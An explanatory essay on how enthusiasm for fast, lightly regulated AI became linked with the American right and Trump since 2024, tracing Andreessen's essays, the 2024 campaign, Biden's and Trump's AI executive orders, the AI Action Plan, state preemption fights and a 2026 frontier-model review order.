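# AI optimism and the American right since 2024

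## What is the package, and what would it mean for AI views to follow party?

Since 2024, enthusiasm for artificial intelligence (AI) has become part of a political program on the American right. Prominent technology investors, the Trump campaign and then officials of the second Trump administration argued for rapid AI development and few rules, and dismissed warnings that the technology could cause a catastrophe. It is much less clear whether ordinary voters have followed them. On September 14, 2026, President Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Later that month, 64% of American adults, and 54% of Republicans, told the polling center AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Those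 answers do not directly contradict the president, since someone worried about jobs or electricity bills can think AI is moving too fast without ever having considered whether machines might take over.

### Four positions that need not go together

"The package" means four positions that many on the right now hold together: companies should develop AI fast, government should regulate it little, AI risk does not deserve serious worry, and Trump and much of his wider program deserve support. AI risk means the possibility of serious harm from AI, up to humans losing control of it or going extinct.

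None of the four views implies another. A doctor may expect AI to cure cancers and still want the government to test every new model before release, as it does with drugs. A libertarian may take the risk of extinction from AI seriously but trust regulators even less than companies. A voter can want an income tax cut and also fear that a machine smarter than its makers would disobey them, since the two questions are unrelated.

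Real people also hold some of the package's views without the others. ABC News reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who run two of the leading AI companies, were calling for more government oversight of AI when Trump wrote his posts. So was Elon Musk. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade* had listed him among the leading figures in the technology world's turn to the right.

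The positions hold together mostly through a story about national strength. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists the parts of that story that appeal to Trump: a race with China that America is winning, a huge buildout of data centers and power plants, technology bosses competing for his attention, a booming stock market, and an expert class telling him no. To anyone who believes that the faster country will win and that China must not, a rule that slows American companies looks self-defeating. That argument deserves to be judged on its merits, but the rivalry alone does not settle the matter. Altman faces the same Chinese competitors, and he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness and that companies would need their government's help with international coordination.

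### The factions and the parties

The tech right consists of technology investors, founders and commentators who back Republicans and want rapid, lightly regulated AI development. Besides Musk, the Washington Examiner names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI. Kate Gage's guide to the groups fighting over AI policy, *The AI factions* (2026), summarizes the tech right's beliefs: AI means abundance, regulation entrenches established companies and helps China, and one federal law should override the states' own AI laws (preemption). Andreessen also advocates accelerationism, the view that people should develop technology, and AI above all, as fast as possible. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* describes the accelerationists' moral argument that AI will save lives, so we owe it to future generations to speed up the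 research. The tech right disagrees with much of Trump's base on other subjects, including immigration, which it largely supports. The technology industry as a whole still leaned Democratic in 2025.

MAGA populists, named for Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again," are Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies and often favor limits on AI. The strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley are well-known examples. In an edition of the guide *The AI Factions* from before the 2026 midterms, Gage describes the tech right and the MAGA base as in "open war" over preemption and surveillance.

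AI safety advocates think that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the companies building it need binding rules now. Their central problem, as Martin Kaste describes it in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, is how engineers can keep something smarter than people on people's side. Specialists call this alignment. Opponents dismiss anyone who thinks AI could cause catastrophe as a "doomer", a label that would also cover the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both signed a statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". The advocates also disagree among themselves. Some want to stop AI development entirely, and Anthropic can look hypocritical to them because it builds the technology while asking for rules.

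Neither party matches any one of these factions. Republican politicians have to please both tech right donors and MAGA populist voters. The left includes both safety advocates and people Gage calls AI populists, who care more about who owns AI than about what it might do. Fights over legislation have crossed party lines, with the progressive senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders siding with Bannon and Hawley against preemption.

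The vocabulary makes all this harder to follow. By June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) was comparing "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone endorses but that means different things to different speakers. According to Gage's glossary, safety advocates use "safety" to talk about extinction and MAGA populists use it to talk about children, while the tech right sees it as a cover for companies that want to write the rules in their own favor. So a poll showing that large majorities of both parties support "AI safety" would be very weak evidence that they agree on AI risk.

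### How well one opinion predicts another

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defines the "constraint" among a set of opinions as how well an observer can predict a person's other opinions after learning one of them. For example, an observer who learns that an American opposes expanding Social Security will guess that the same person opposes sharply progressive income taxes, and will probably be right. For the package, the question is whether knowing that someone wants fewer rules on AI helps predict their views on tariffs or Trump.

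Converse thought that logic explained little of this. In his day, the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, who argued just as well from temperance doctrine. The Shakers were a celibate religious sect that withdrew from the world and dressed plainly, yet they eagerly invented labor-saving machines, including a forerunner of the washing machine. In Converse's account, a tiny number of people assemble ideas into packages, which everyone else receives. Many people learn which ideas go together, but far fewer learn why. One way people learn which ideas go together is through party cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders about which position supporters should hold.

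People who don't learn which political positions go together don't adopt them as a package. One man in Converse's interviews called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich. But he firmly favored leaving electric power and housing to private business.

Converse warned against assuming that voters hold the same combinations of opinions as the politicians they vote for. He compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public, on questions ranging from federal housing to foreign aid. He measured how closely answers were related with a coefficient that is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The coefficient between issue positions and party preference averaged 0.39 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public. The coefficient between positions on different domestic issues, where voters might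 be expected to be most consistent, was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public.

Those figures are almost seventy years old, and Americans have changed since. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) found that in election surveys from 1972 to 2004, the correlation between people's opinions and their party rose substantially, while the correlation between one opinion and another hardly changed.

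Opinions on two issues can each correlate with party but only very weakly with each other. Suppose that opinions on AI rules and on immigration each correlate with party at 0.3, and that only party connects them. They will then correlate with each other at 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Voters could therefore divide by party over AI without holding anything much like the package. In more recent work, however, the sociologist Austin Kozlowski, a guest on the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, finds that people increasingly line up their opinions with one another as well as with their party.

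### Sorting and polarization

Party sorting means that people's views on an issue increasingly match their party, whatever the cause. Polarization means that the views of two groups move further apart. The two often occur together, so an example with invented numbers helps distinguish them.

Imagine 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans who rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10. At the start, each party has 50 worried members, who all answer 6, and 50 calm members, who all answer 4.

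| | Worried camp's answer | Calm camp's answer | Worried Democrats | Worried Republicans | Gap between party averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Sorting only | 6 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Polarization only | 9 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 9 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 4.8 |

With sorting only, the country as a whole is as worried as before, and no one's answer is more extreme than the answers at the start. Thirty calm Democrats and thirty worried Republicans may have traded either parties or opinions; the table would look the same. With polarization only, the camps are 8 points apart instead of 2, but knowing someone's party doesn't help predict which camp they are in.

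Sorting alone opens a gap between the party averages, so a reader who sees only those averages can easily mistake it for a hardening of opinion. Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, argues that commentators on American politics have made this mistake for years. In his view, the public's political middle is about as large as it was in the 1970s but no longer has a home in either party. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, replied that a number of scholars had documented polarization among ordinary voters too, closely tied to polarization among politicians. Mason (2015) described a field divided over whether polarization existed. Part of the problem is that people use "polarization" without saying which two groups they mean. Party averages also leave out people who say they belong to no party, who by Fiorina's count make up as much as 40% of the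 electorate.

### Three claims

People who say that AI has "become partisan" may be making any of three claims:

- **Leaders joined the positions.** Investors, candidates and officials on the right put fast development, light regulation, dismissal of AI risk and support for Trump into one program.
- **Voters' AI views now correlate with party.** Republicans and Democrats in the general public give different answers about AI.
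- **Party identity causes the correlation.** They give different answers because they are Republicans and Democrats.

Leaders' speeches, donations, executive orders and votes in Congress are on record, but they don't establish that voters followed. Fiorina finds that politicians and activists usually sort first and the attentive public later, sometimes much later. On abortion, delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. Republican and Democratic voters began to separate only after 1992, and they still had not fully sorted by 2012, when the platforms were far apart. The AI package dates only from about 2024, so voters may not have had time to sort on it.

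Evidence of a correlation among voters has to come from polls that report answers by party. One good poll is enough to establish a gap, but establishing sorting, which means that the gap has grown, requires asking the same question at several dates.

Causation is harder to establish, because at least two other explanations would produce the same polls. People could be leaving a party over AI, although Fiorina reads the research as showing that Americans more often change their opinions to suit their party than change party to suit their opinions. One study of abortion found the reverse. Or something else could influence both party and opinion. A man who distrusts government regulation in general may vote Republican and oppose AI rules for that reason, without taking instruction from anybody. Age, education, religion and experience with AI at work could also influence both.

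To study what causes a partisan gap in opinion, researchers can show randomly chosen people a party cue and compare their answers with everyone else's, or interview the same people repeatedly while politicians change position. Converse described a voter who likes both a policy and the party that favors it, until the party switches sides. Whichever opinion she then changes, of the policy or of the party, was the less central to her. A cue that moves opinion in a survey experiment may not be what produced the gap in the country.

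The same tests apply to both parties. A Democrat who grows alarmed about AI because Trump calls the alarm a hoax is following party as much as a Republican who calms down for the same reason. Either may still be right about AI, and following party isn't necessarily foolish. A voter with no time to read about alignment may sensibly adopt the view of people she trusts, who may have looked at the evidence.

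## How did investors' optimism about AI become part of the 2024 Trump campaign?

The investor Marc Andreessen published his case for AI a year before he endorsed Trump. He co-founded Netscape, whose browser helped start the dotcom boom, and later founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. In June 2023 the firm posted his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Andreessen said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023). So he was already trying to influence policy, though he had not yet picked a candidate.

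### Two essays from 2023

Andreessen argued that human intelligence lies behind almost everything people value, so a technology that adds to it could improve almost everything. He rejected four common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, destroy jobs, or make inequality much worse. He accepted a fifth, that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, but thought existing laws and AI-powered defenses could deal with it. He believed the greatest danger was that China would come to dominate AI, and concluded that America should build it as fast as possible.

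Andreessen called the fear of extinction a category error. He wrote that AI is math and code that people own and control, that evolution never gave it goals, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the worry does not depend on AI being alive. A chess program isn't alive, yet it reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent, and safety advocates worry that a far more capable system will take actions its makers didn't want. Andreessen made a stronger point when he asked what evidence would prove the fear wrong, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone.

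Andreessen explained support for AI rules with a story that economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and described them as an apocalyptic cult. In his version, the bootleggers were companies that would gain from rules that kept out competitors, and anyone paid to warn about AI.

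The essay also tied AI to a fight conservatives already cared about. Andreessen presented "AI alignment" as the successor to content moderation on social media, and warned readers about "thought police" and "partisan social engineers" among the coastal elites. Specialists don't usually use the term this way, but his framing gave people angry about Facebook deleting posts a reason to distrust AI safety.

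In October 2023 Andreessen followed with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which openly embraced accelerationism. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. He also claimed that a campaign against technology had demoralized society for sixty years under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "ESG" (investing by environmental and social criteria).

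Andreessen insisted that techno-optimism was "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", with adherents on the left and the right. Meyer disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023), and the manifesto's list of enemies supports Meyer. Anyone who already despised ESG could learn from the list to dismiss AI risk too, without considering any argument about AI. Converse thought a small number of people package beliefs this way for everyone else, though Andreessen's package did not yet include support for Trump.

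### What Biden's order required

Two weeks after the manifesto, President Biden signed his main executive order on AI. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government how they were protecting those models and how the models had performed in safety tests. The tests covered, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. For legal authority, Biden used the Defense Production Act (Defense One, 2024), a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense.

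Until the Commerce Department chose its own threshold, companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size would need nearly twelve days at full capacity to train a model that reached the main threshold. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about a fifth of that much computation to train, according to outside estimates.

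The order did not cap the size of models or require anyone to apply for a license. TechCrunch (2024) later described it as a series of voluntary commitments, but its reporting rules were mandatory. Those rules would have applied to very few startups, though. They also partly addressed Andreessen's question about danger zones, since the government would have seen test results on the abilities that people feared.

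There were still reasonable objections. The Commerce Department could change the threshold, so a startup had no guarantee of staying below it. Andreessen and Horowitz argued that government should regulate particular uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, says in its *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". His argument doesn't depend on any particular view of AI risk, and it applies equally to AI orders from Republican presidents.

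Much of the order dealt with privacy, workers, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI rather than catastrophic risks. One of its eight guiding principles was "advancing equity and civil rights", and Republicans soon focused more on that principle than on the reporting rules.

### The summer of 2024

In December 2023, Horowitz announced that his firm would start donating to "techno-optimist" candidates, as Karpf recounts in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). The same month, at a rally in Iowa, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order. The investors and Trump thus both opposed the order well before they joined forces.

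In June 2024 David Sacks, who later became Trump's AI adviser, hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that raised about $12 million. Trump told the guests that he would be the "crypto president".

On July 5, Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024). "Little Tech" is their name for startups. They believe large companies try to strangle startups by getting the government to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. They said they would support or oppose politicians based on their treatment of startups, "regardless of party".

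At about the same time, the two men had a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club in New Jersey. The Republican Party (2024) released its platform on July 8, with two sentences on AI. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called "dangerous", because in their view it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place they supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage directly follows a promise to end the Democrats' "Crypto crackdown".

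Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a scathing attack on both investors, credits them with getting Trump to rewrite part of his platform, which probably overstates their influence. The dinner took place only a few days before the platform came out, and Trump had made the main promise seven months earlier. Andreessen said only that they had discussed the topics with Trump and "confirmed all this". According to Techdirt's transcript, he left out the word "Leftwing" when he read the passage aloud on the firm's podcast.

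According to Horowitz, Trump said at the dinner that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because a world in which China won would be very bad. Trump favored speed and opposed Biden's rules, but unlike Andreessen, he did not dismiss the risks. The platform does not mention catastrophe, and in 2024 the campaign had not clearly adopted the investors' dismissal of AI risk.

Both parties also made the argument about China. In her convention speech, Kamala Harris promised that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century, according to GZERO Media. The Democratic platform differed mainly in calling for regulation to catch up with innovation.

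On July 15 Trump chose Senator JD Vance as his running mate. Vance had worked in venture capital for Peter Thiel, who then helped pay for his 2022 Senate campaign. At a Senate hearing a few days before his selection, Vance worried that leading AI companies were talking up the dangers of AI to get rules that would protect them from competitors, which is Andreessen's point about bootleggers. Vance's selection brought the investors closer to the campaign but didn't meet all their demands. *The Little Tech Agenda* listed blocked mergers among its grievances, and Vance had praised Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who was well known for trying to block them.

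The day after Trump picked Vance, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast. They did not discuss Vance (Hetzner, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, 2024). On July 17 Sacks posted a list of Trump's supporters in technology, which Fortune (2024) reproduced. It included Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Horowitz, and ended with "Come on in, the water's warm." Andreessen's manifesto had used nearly the same words to invite readers to join the techno-optimists.

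Republican activists had not asked for this. Many delegates at the party's convention that week wanted a Trump administration to deal with privacy, misinformation and AI's effect on workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024).

### How much of the case was about AI?

*The Little Tech Agenda* lists six ways government had turned against startups. It says regulators were investigating and threatening blockchain companies and preparing to do the same to AI companies. Regulators were also pressing banks to drop startups the regulators disliked, and stopping big companies from buying startups. Federal agencies preferred to buy from large, established suppliers. And the Biden administration had proposed taxing unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold.

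One of the six complaints is mainly about AI, and Andreessen and Horowitz described that one as still under way. Regulators' actions on AI had been fairly ordinary by then. The FTC had warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI could do, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders using AI that they still had to explain why they turned a customer down. Bored Reading concludes that such rules had more to do with familiar kinds of lying than with technology.

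The two men spent about 23 of the podcast episode's 91 minutes on AI, 15 on crypto and 13 on taxes, according to the chapter times of The Ben & Marc Show (2024). They claimed that Biden's order would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few giant companies.

Andreessen called the tax proposal "the final straw" and "the thing that tipped me", in the words Hetzner quotes. The proposed rate was 25%, for people worth more than $100 million. A founder whose stake rose on paper from $100 million to $300 million after a funding round might owe $50 million in cash without having been paid anything. Andreessen predicted that founders would have to keep selling pieces of their companies to pay the tax, that talented people would go to work for Google, and that venture capital would end. He left out a provision that would have let people with mostly illiquid wealth defer the tax on such holdings in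 return for an extra charge when they sold.

The firm's political spending was mostly about crypto. By July 2024 it had given nearly $50 million to political committees, Karpf reports, most of it to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC. Horowitz described the firm on the podcast as the world's largest blockchain investor.

AI was a real part of the two men's case for Trump, but Biden's AI order alone probably would not have led them to endorse him, because its reporting rules hardly affected the startups they were defending. Without the order, they would still have had the tax, the crypto cases and the blocked mergers to complain about.

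### The meetings at the White House

After the election, Andreessen gave AI a bigger role in explaining his decision to endorse Trump. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan about meetings with Biden officials in the spring of 2024, which he called "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in", according to Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. He said the officials told him that two or three large companies would build AI under complete government control, and that nobody should bother to start a new one. When Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that, Andreessen answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*.

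Andreessen has told the story several times. In the July podcast, he said that officials had compared AI to nuclear physics, telling him that the government had once made whole areas of physics secret and could do the same to any area of math that led "in a bad direction". He presented this as a verbatim quotation. In an account that Mind Matters quotes, he places the meetings in May 2024 and describes the officials as very senior people in the White House's "inner core".

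These versions are reasonably consistent, but they all come from Andreessen. TechCrunch pointed out in December 2024 that nobody knew how the others in the room would recall the conversation, or even who they were. Andreessen and Horowitz had said in July that they met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but that doesn't establish which of them, if any, said the words Andreessen quotes. TechCrunch reports that Sam Altman disputes Andreessen's description. Altman knew the administration's AI policy from his own dealings with it, but he is hardly neutral, since OpenAI would presumably have been one of the favored companies.

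MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports approvingly that in March 2026 Sacks replied "True" to a video of Andreessen's claims. His reply does not corroborate them, because he was a private investor in the spring of 2024 and the meetings were with Andreessen and Horowitz.

The public record doesn't show such a plan. Biden's order directed agencies to promote competition in AI, including by small developers, and to address the risks of dominant companies controlling chips and computing power. In July 2024, about two months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open models, which anyone can download and build on. A government that wanted only two or three AI companies would have had good reason to restrict them. Still, officials sometimes say things in private that never become policy, and Andreessen says they were describing a second Biden term, which never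 happened. Perhaps someone mentioned nuclear secrecy to illustrate the extent of the government's powers, and Andreessen took it as a threat. The meetings may well have frightened him, but his word alone is weak evidence that the administration meant to do what he feared.

### Did AI views lead to Trump, or the other way round?

Andreessen cannot have taken his optimism about AI from Trump's party, because he published it more than a year before he endorsed Trump, and he had supported Democrats for most of his life. The Free Press lists Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton as Democrats he had supported. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he also mentioned "a brief detour" to Mitt Romney. By late 2024 he had given at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump.

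He may have backed Trump for reasons other than AI. Either a general dislike of regulation or financial interest could explain both the essays and the endorsement. TechCrunch notes that his firm had invested in the AI companies xAI, Mistral and Character.AI. Rules on AI could reduce the value of those stakes, just as crypto enforcement threatened its blockchain investments and the proposed tax threatened the whole business. Karpf's title sums up the case that "Little Tech" is a respectable name for the firm's own interests.

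Andreessen makes a version of this argument in his essay when he calls people paid by safety organizations probable bootleggers. The same reasoning applies to people with a stake in an AI company. But he also wrote that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and that their arguments should be considered on their merits. He is right, and this applies to safety researchers as much as to investors. Investors can also believe in AI before they have money in it. Someone who expects AI to be the best thing civilization has ever made will naturally buy shares in it, so the investments don't show that the belief is insincere.

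The investors' motives are better judged by how they respond when Trump's policy goes against what they said they wanted. Techdirt observes that by mid-2026 Trump's administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and made OpenAI limit the release of another, yet Andreessen and Horowitz had not publicly expressed regret for endorsing him. Techdirt concludes that they wanted access to power all along. It quotes another technology investor, Jason Calacanis, who answered "Because Biden didn't return their calls" when asked why Silicon Valley had been so upset with Biden.

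This explanation has some merit, since the two men complained on the podcast that they could not get a meeting with Biden or with the head of the agency that was suing crypto companies. But they may be silent because they are lobbying in private, or because they think a Democrat would have been worse for crypto and taxes. Access is also partly a way to influence policy. Calacanis himself said that people who get access can change a regulation that makes no sense to them.

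Optimism about AI and investments in it did not by themselves determine which candidate people in technology supported. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who invests in AI and writes enthusiastically about it, was one of Harris's major donors. Fortune (2024) reports that in October 2024, three months after endorsing Trump, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would also donate to support Harris because she was an old friend.

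Elon Musk is the best-known counterexample among Trump's supporters. He endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent more than $250 million on the election. In August he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Musk's company, xAI, was building models on that scale. Andreessen's firm, an investor in xAI, fought the bill. California's Democratic-controlled legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

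Samuel Hammond, an economist at a conservative-leaning technology think tank, took AI risk seriously but still argued for Trump. In 2023 he had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. In 2024 he wrote "The EA Case for Trump", addressed to effective altruists, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the research on AI risk. His discussion of the election on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump* included the race with China, limits on the sale of advanced chips, and immigration reform. Someone who disagreed with Andreessen about the danger of AI could still conclude that Trump would handle it better than Harris.

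## How far did the Trump administration turn the package into policy?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, along with many other Biden orders, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Companies training the largest models no longer had to report their safety tests to the government.

Trump signed a replacement for Biden's order three days later. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made American dominance in AI a goal of federal policy and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for reaching it. Officials also had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies buy AI and manage its risks, according to Government Technology. ETO AGORA (2025), an archive of AI laws and policies, classifies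 the order as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies.

The order called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the White House repeated the Republican platform's phrase about free speech and human flourishing in its fact sheet. So within a week of taking office, Trump had put Andreessen's link between AI and the fight over online speech into an official document.

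### Vance in Paris

On February 11, Vice President Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of an international series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and making AI good for workers.

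Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit linked AI to more causes than any earlier official statement had. He said that building power plants and chip factories would win the future and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He promised never to restrict Americans' free speech, according to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). He also accused hostile governments of using AI to rewrite history and censor speech, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He aimed his promise to workers more at MAGA populists than at investors.

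Vance didn't argue that an AI catastrophe was impossible. He said his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a line that Hodges (2025) quotes approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The speech had no legal force, but the United States also did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 nations backed at the summit (AP, 2025).

### The safety institute loses "safety"

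Biden's Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and develop ways of testing them. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also told the center to oppose foreign rules that burden American technology companies.

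Most of the institute's technical work continued at the center, under a name that suited the administration. Lutnick told the center to keep making voluntary testing agreements with companies and to lead unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries.

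### The Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In a copy that Chiang posted, the preface carries the names of Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and cites Vance's speech. Fortune (2025) describes Sacks, Kratsios and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, as leading advocates of Silicon Valley's belief in speed and minimal regulation.

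Much of the administration's AI Action Plan reads like the tech right's program with other conservative causes added. The plan rejects "radical climate dogma" in a passage about building data centers and power plants. It recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidelines on AI risk. It also recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send AI-related funding.

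But the plan also takes several technical risks seriously:

- **Interpretability**, the study of what happens inside a model. The plan concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It recommends a research program on this problem, on controlling AI systems, and on making them resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA would lead it.
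- **Evaluation.** Agencies should develop better tests of AI systems. CAISI should work with companies to test the most advanced models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
- **Security.** The government should help companies protect their models from theft, share information about AI-related threats, and make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

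The plan never mentions human extinction, and its recommendations do not require companies to do anything. But it acknowledges that AI developers don't fully understand their own systems, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's reassurance that AI is only math and code that people control. Safety advocates could support most of the research the plan recommends, though many would want the tests to be mandatory.

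Trump signed three executive orders with the plan, which Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes. One speeds up federal permits for data centers, along with the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. Another promotes exports of American chips, models and software as a bundle, which makes AI part of trade policy and the rivalry with China.

The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is the clearest case of a conservative cause becoming an AI rule. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. Contracts must require vendors to follow these principles, and a vendor that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down. The order covers only what the government buys, and it says the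 federal government should hesitate to regulate the private market. But a company that doesn't want to train a separate model for federal customers might change the one it sells to everybody.

### The campaign against state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Trump tried another way to limit those laws in December with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opens by saying that Biden had tried to "paralyze this industry".

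A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. Trump therefore told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

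The order connects preemption to the fight over "woke" AI. Its main example is a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which it says could force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against the law, according to Pillsbury (2026).

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* objects that Trump offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, though it accepts that companies have a reasonable complaint about having to follow different rules in every state. By its count, at least 38 states had passed some AI-related law by late 2025. They included California, whose SB 53 requires developers to publish updates on their security protocols and protects employees who report dangers. Those laws remain in force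 until a court or Congress acts.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative framework. The White House asked for a law overriding state rules that place undue burdens on AI, and for protections for children, creators, and households that might otherwise pay for data centers' electricity. It also asked Congress to stop officials from pressuring AI companies to censor lawful speech, and opposed a new federal AI regulator. The framework combines the tech right's main demand with several that MAGA populists could like, but it is only a set of requests. Pillsbury reports that in early June lawmakers released a bipartisan discussion draft that would temporarily preempt some state laws.

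### A warning from Mythos

Most of the administration's actions had fit the package, but that changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic feared that widespread access would help attackers cripple critical infrastructure. Officials spent weeks drafting an order under which companies would voluntarily let the government examine such models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it.

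According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Fortune names Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, as leaders of a last-minute campaign against it. A Washington Post editorial, which Nonzero quotes and disputes, gave their side an argument beyond self-interest, warning that a review limited to cybersecurity could easily spread to vaguer "safety" concerns and erode America's lead.

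Trump signed a narrower order on June 2. The review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process is supposed to work as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
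2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can then choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their weaknesses before attackers find them.

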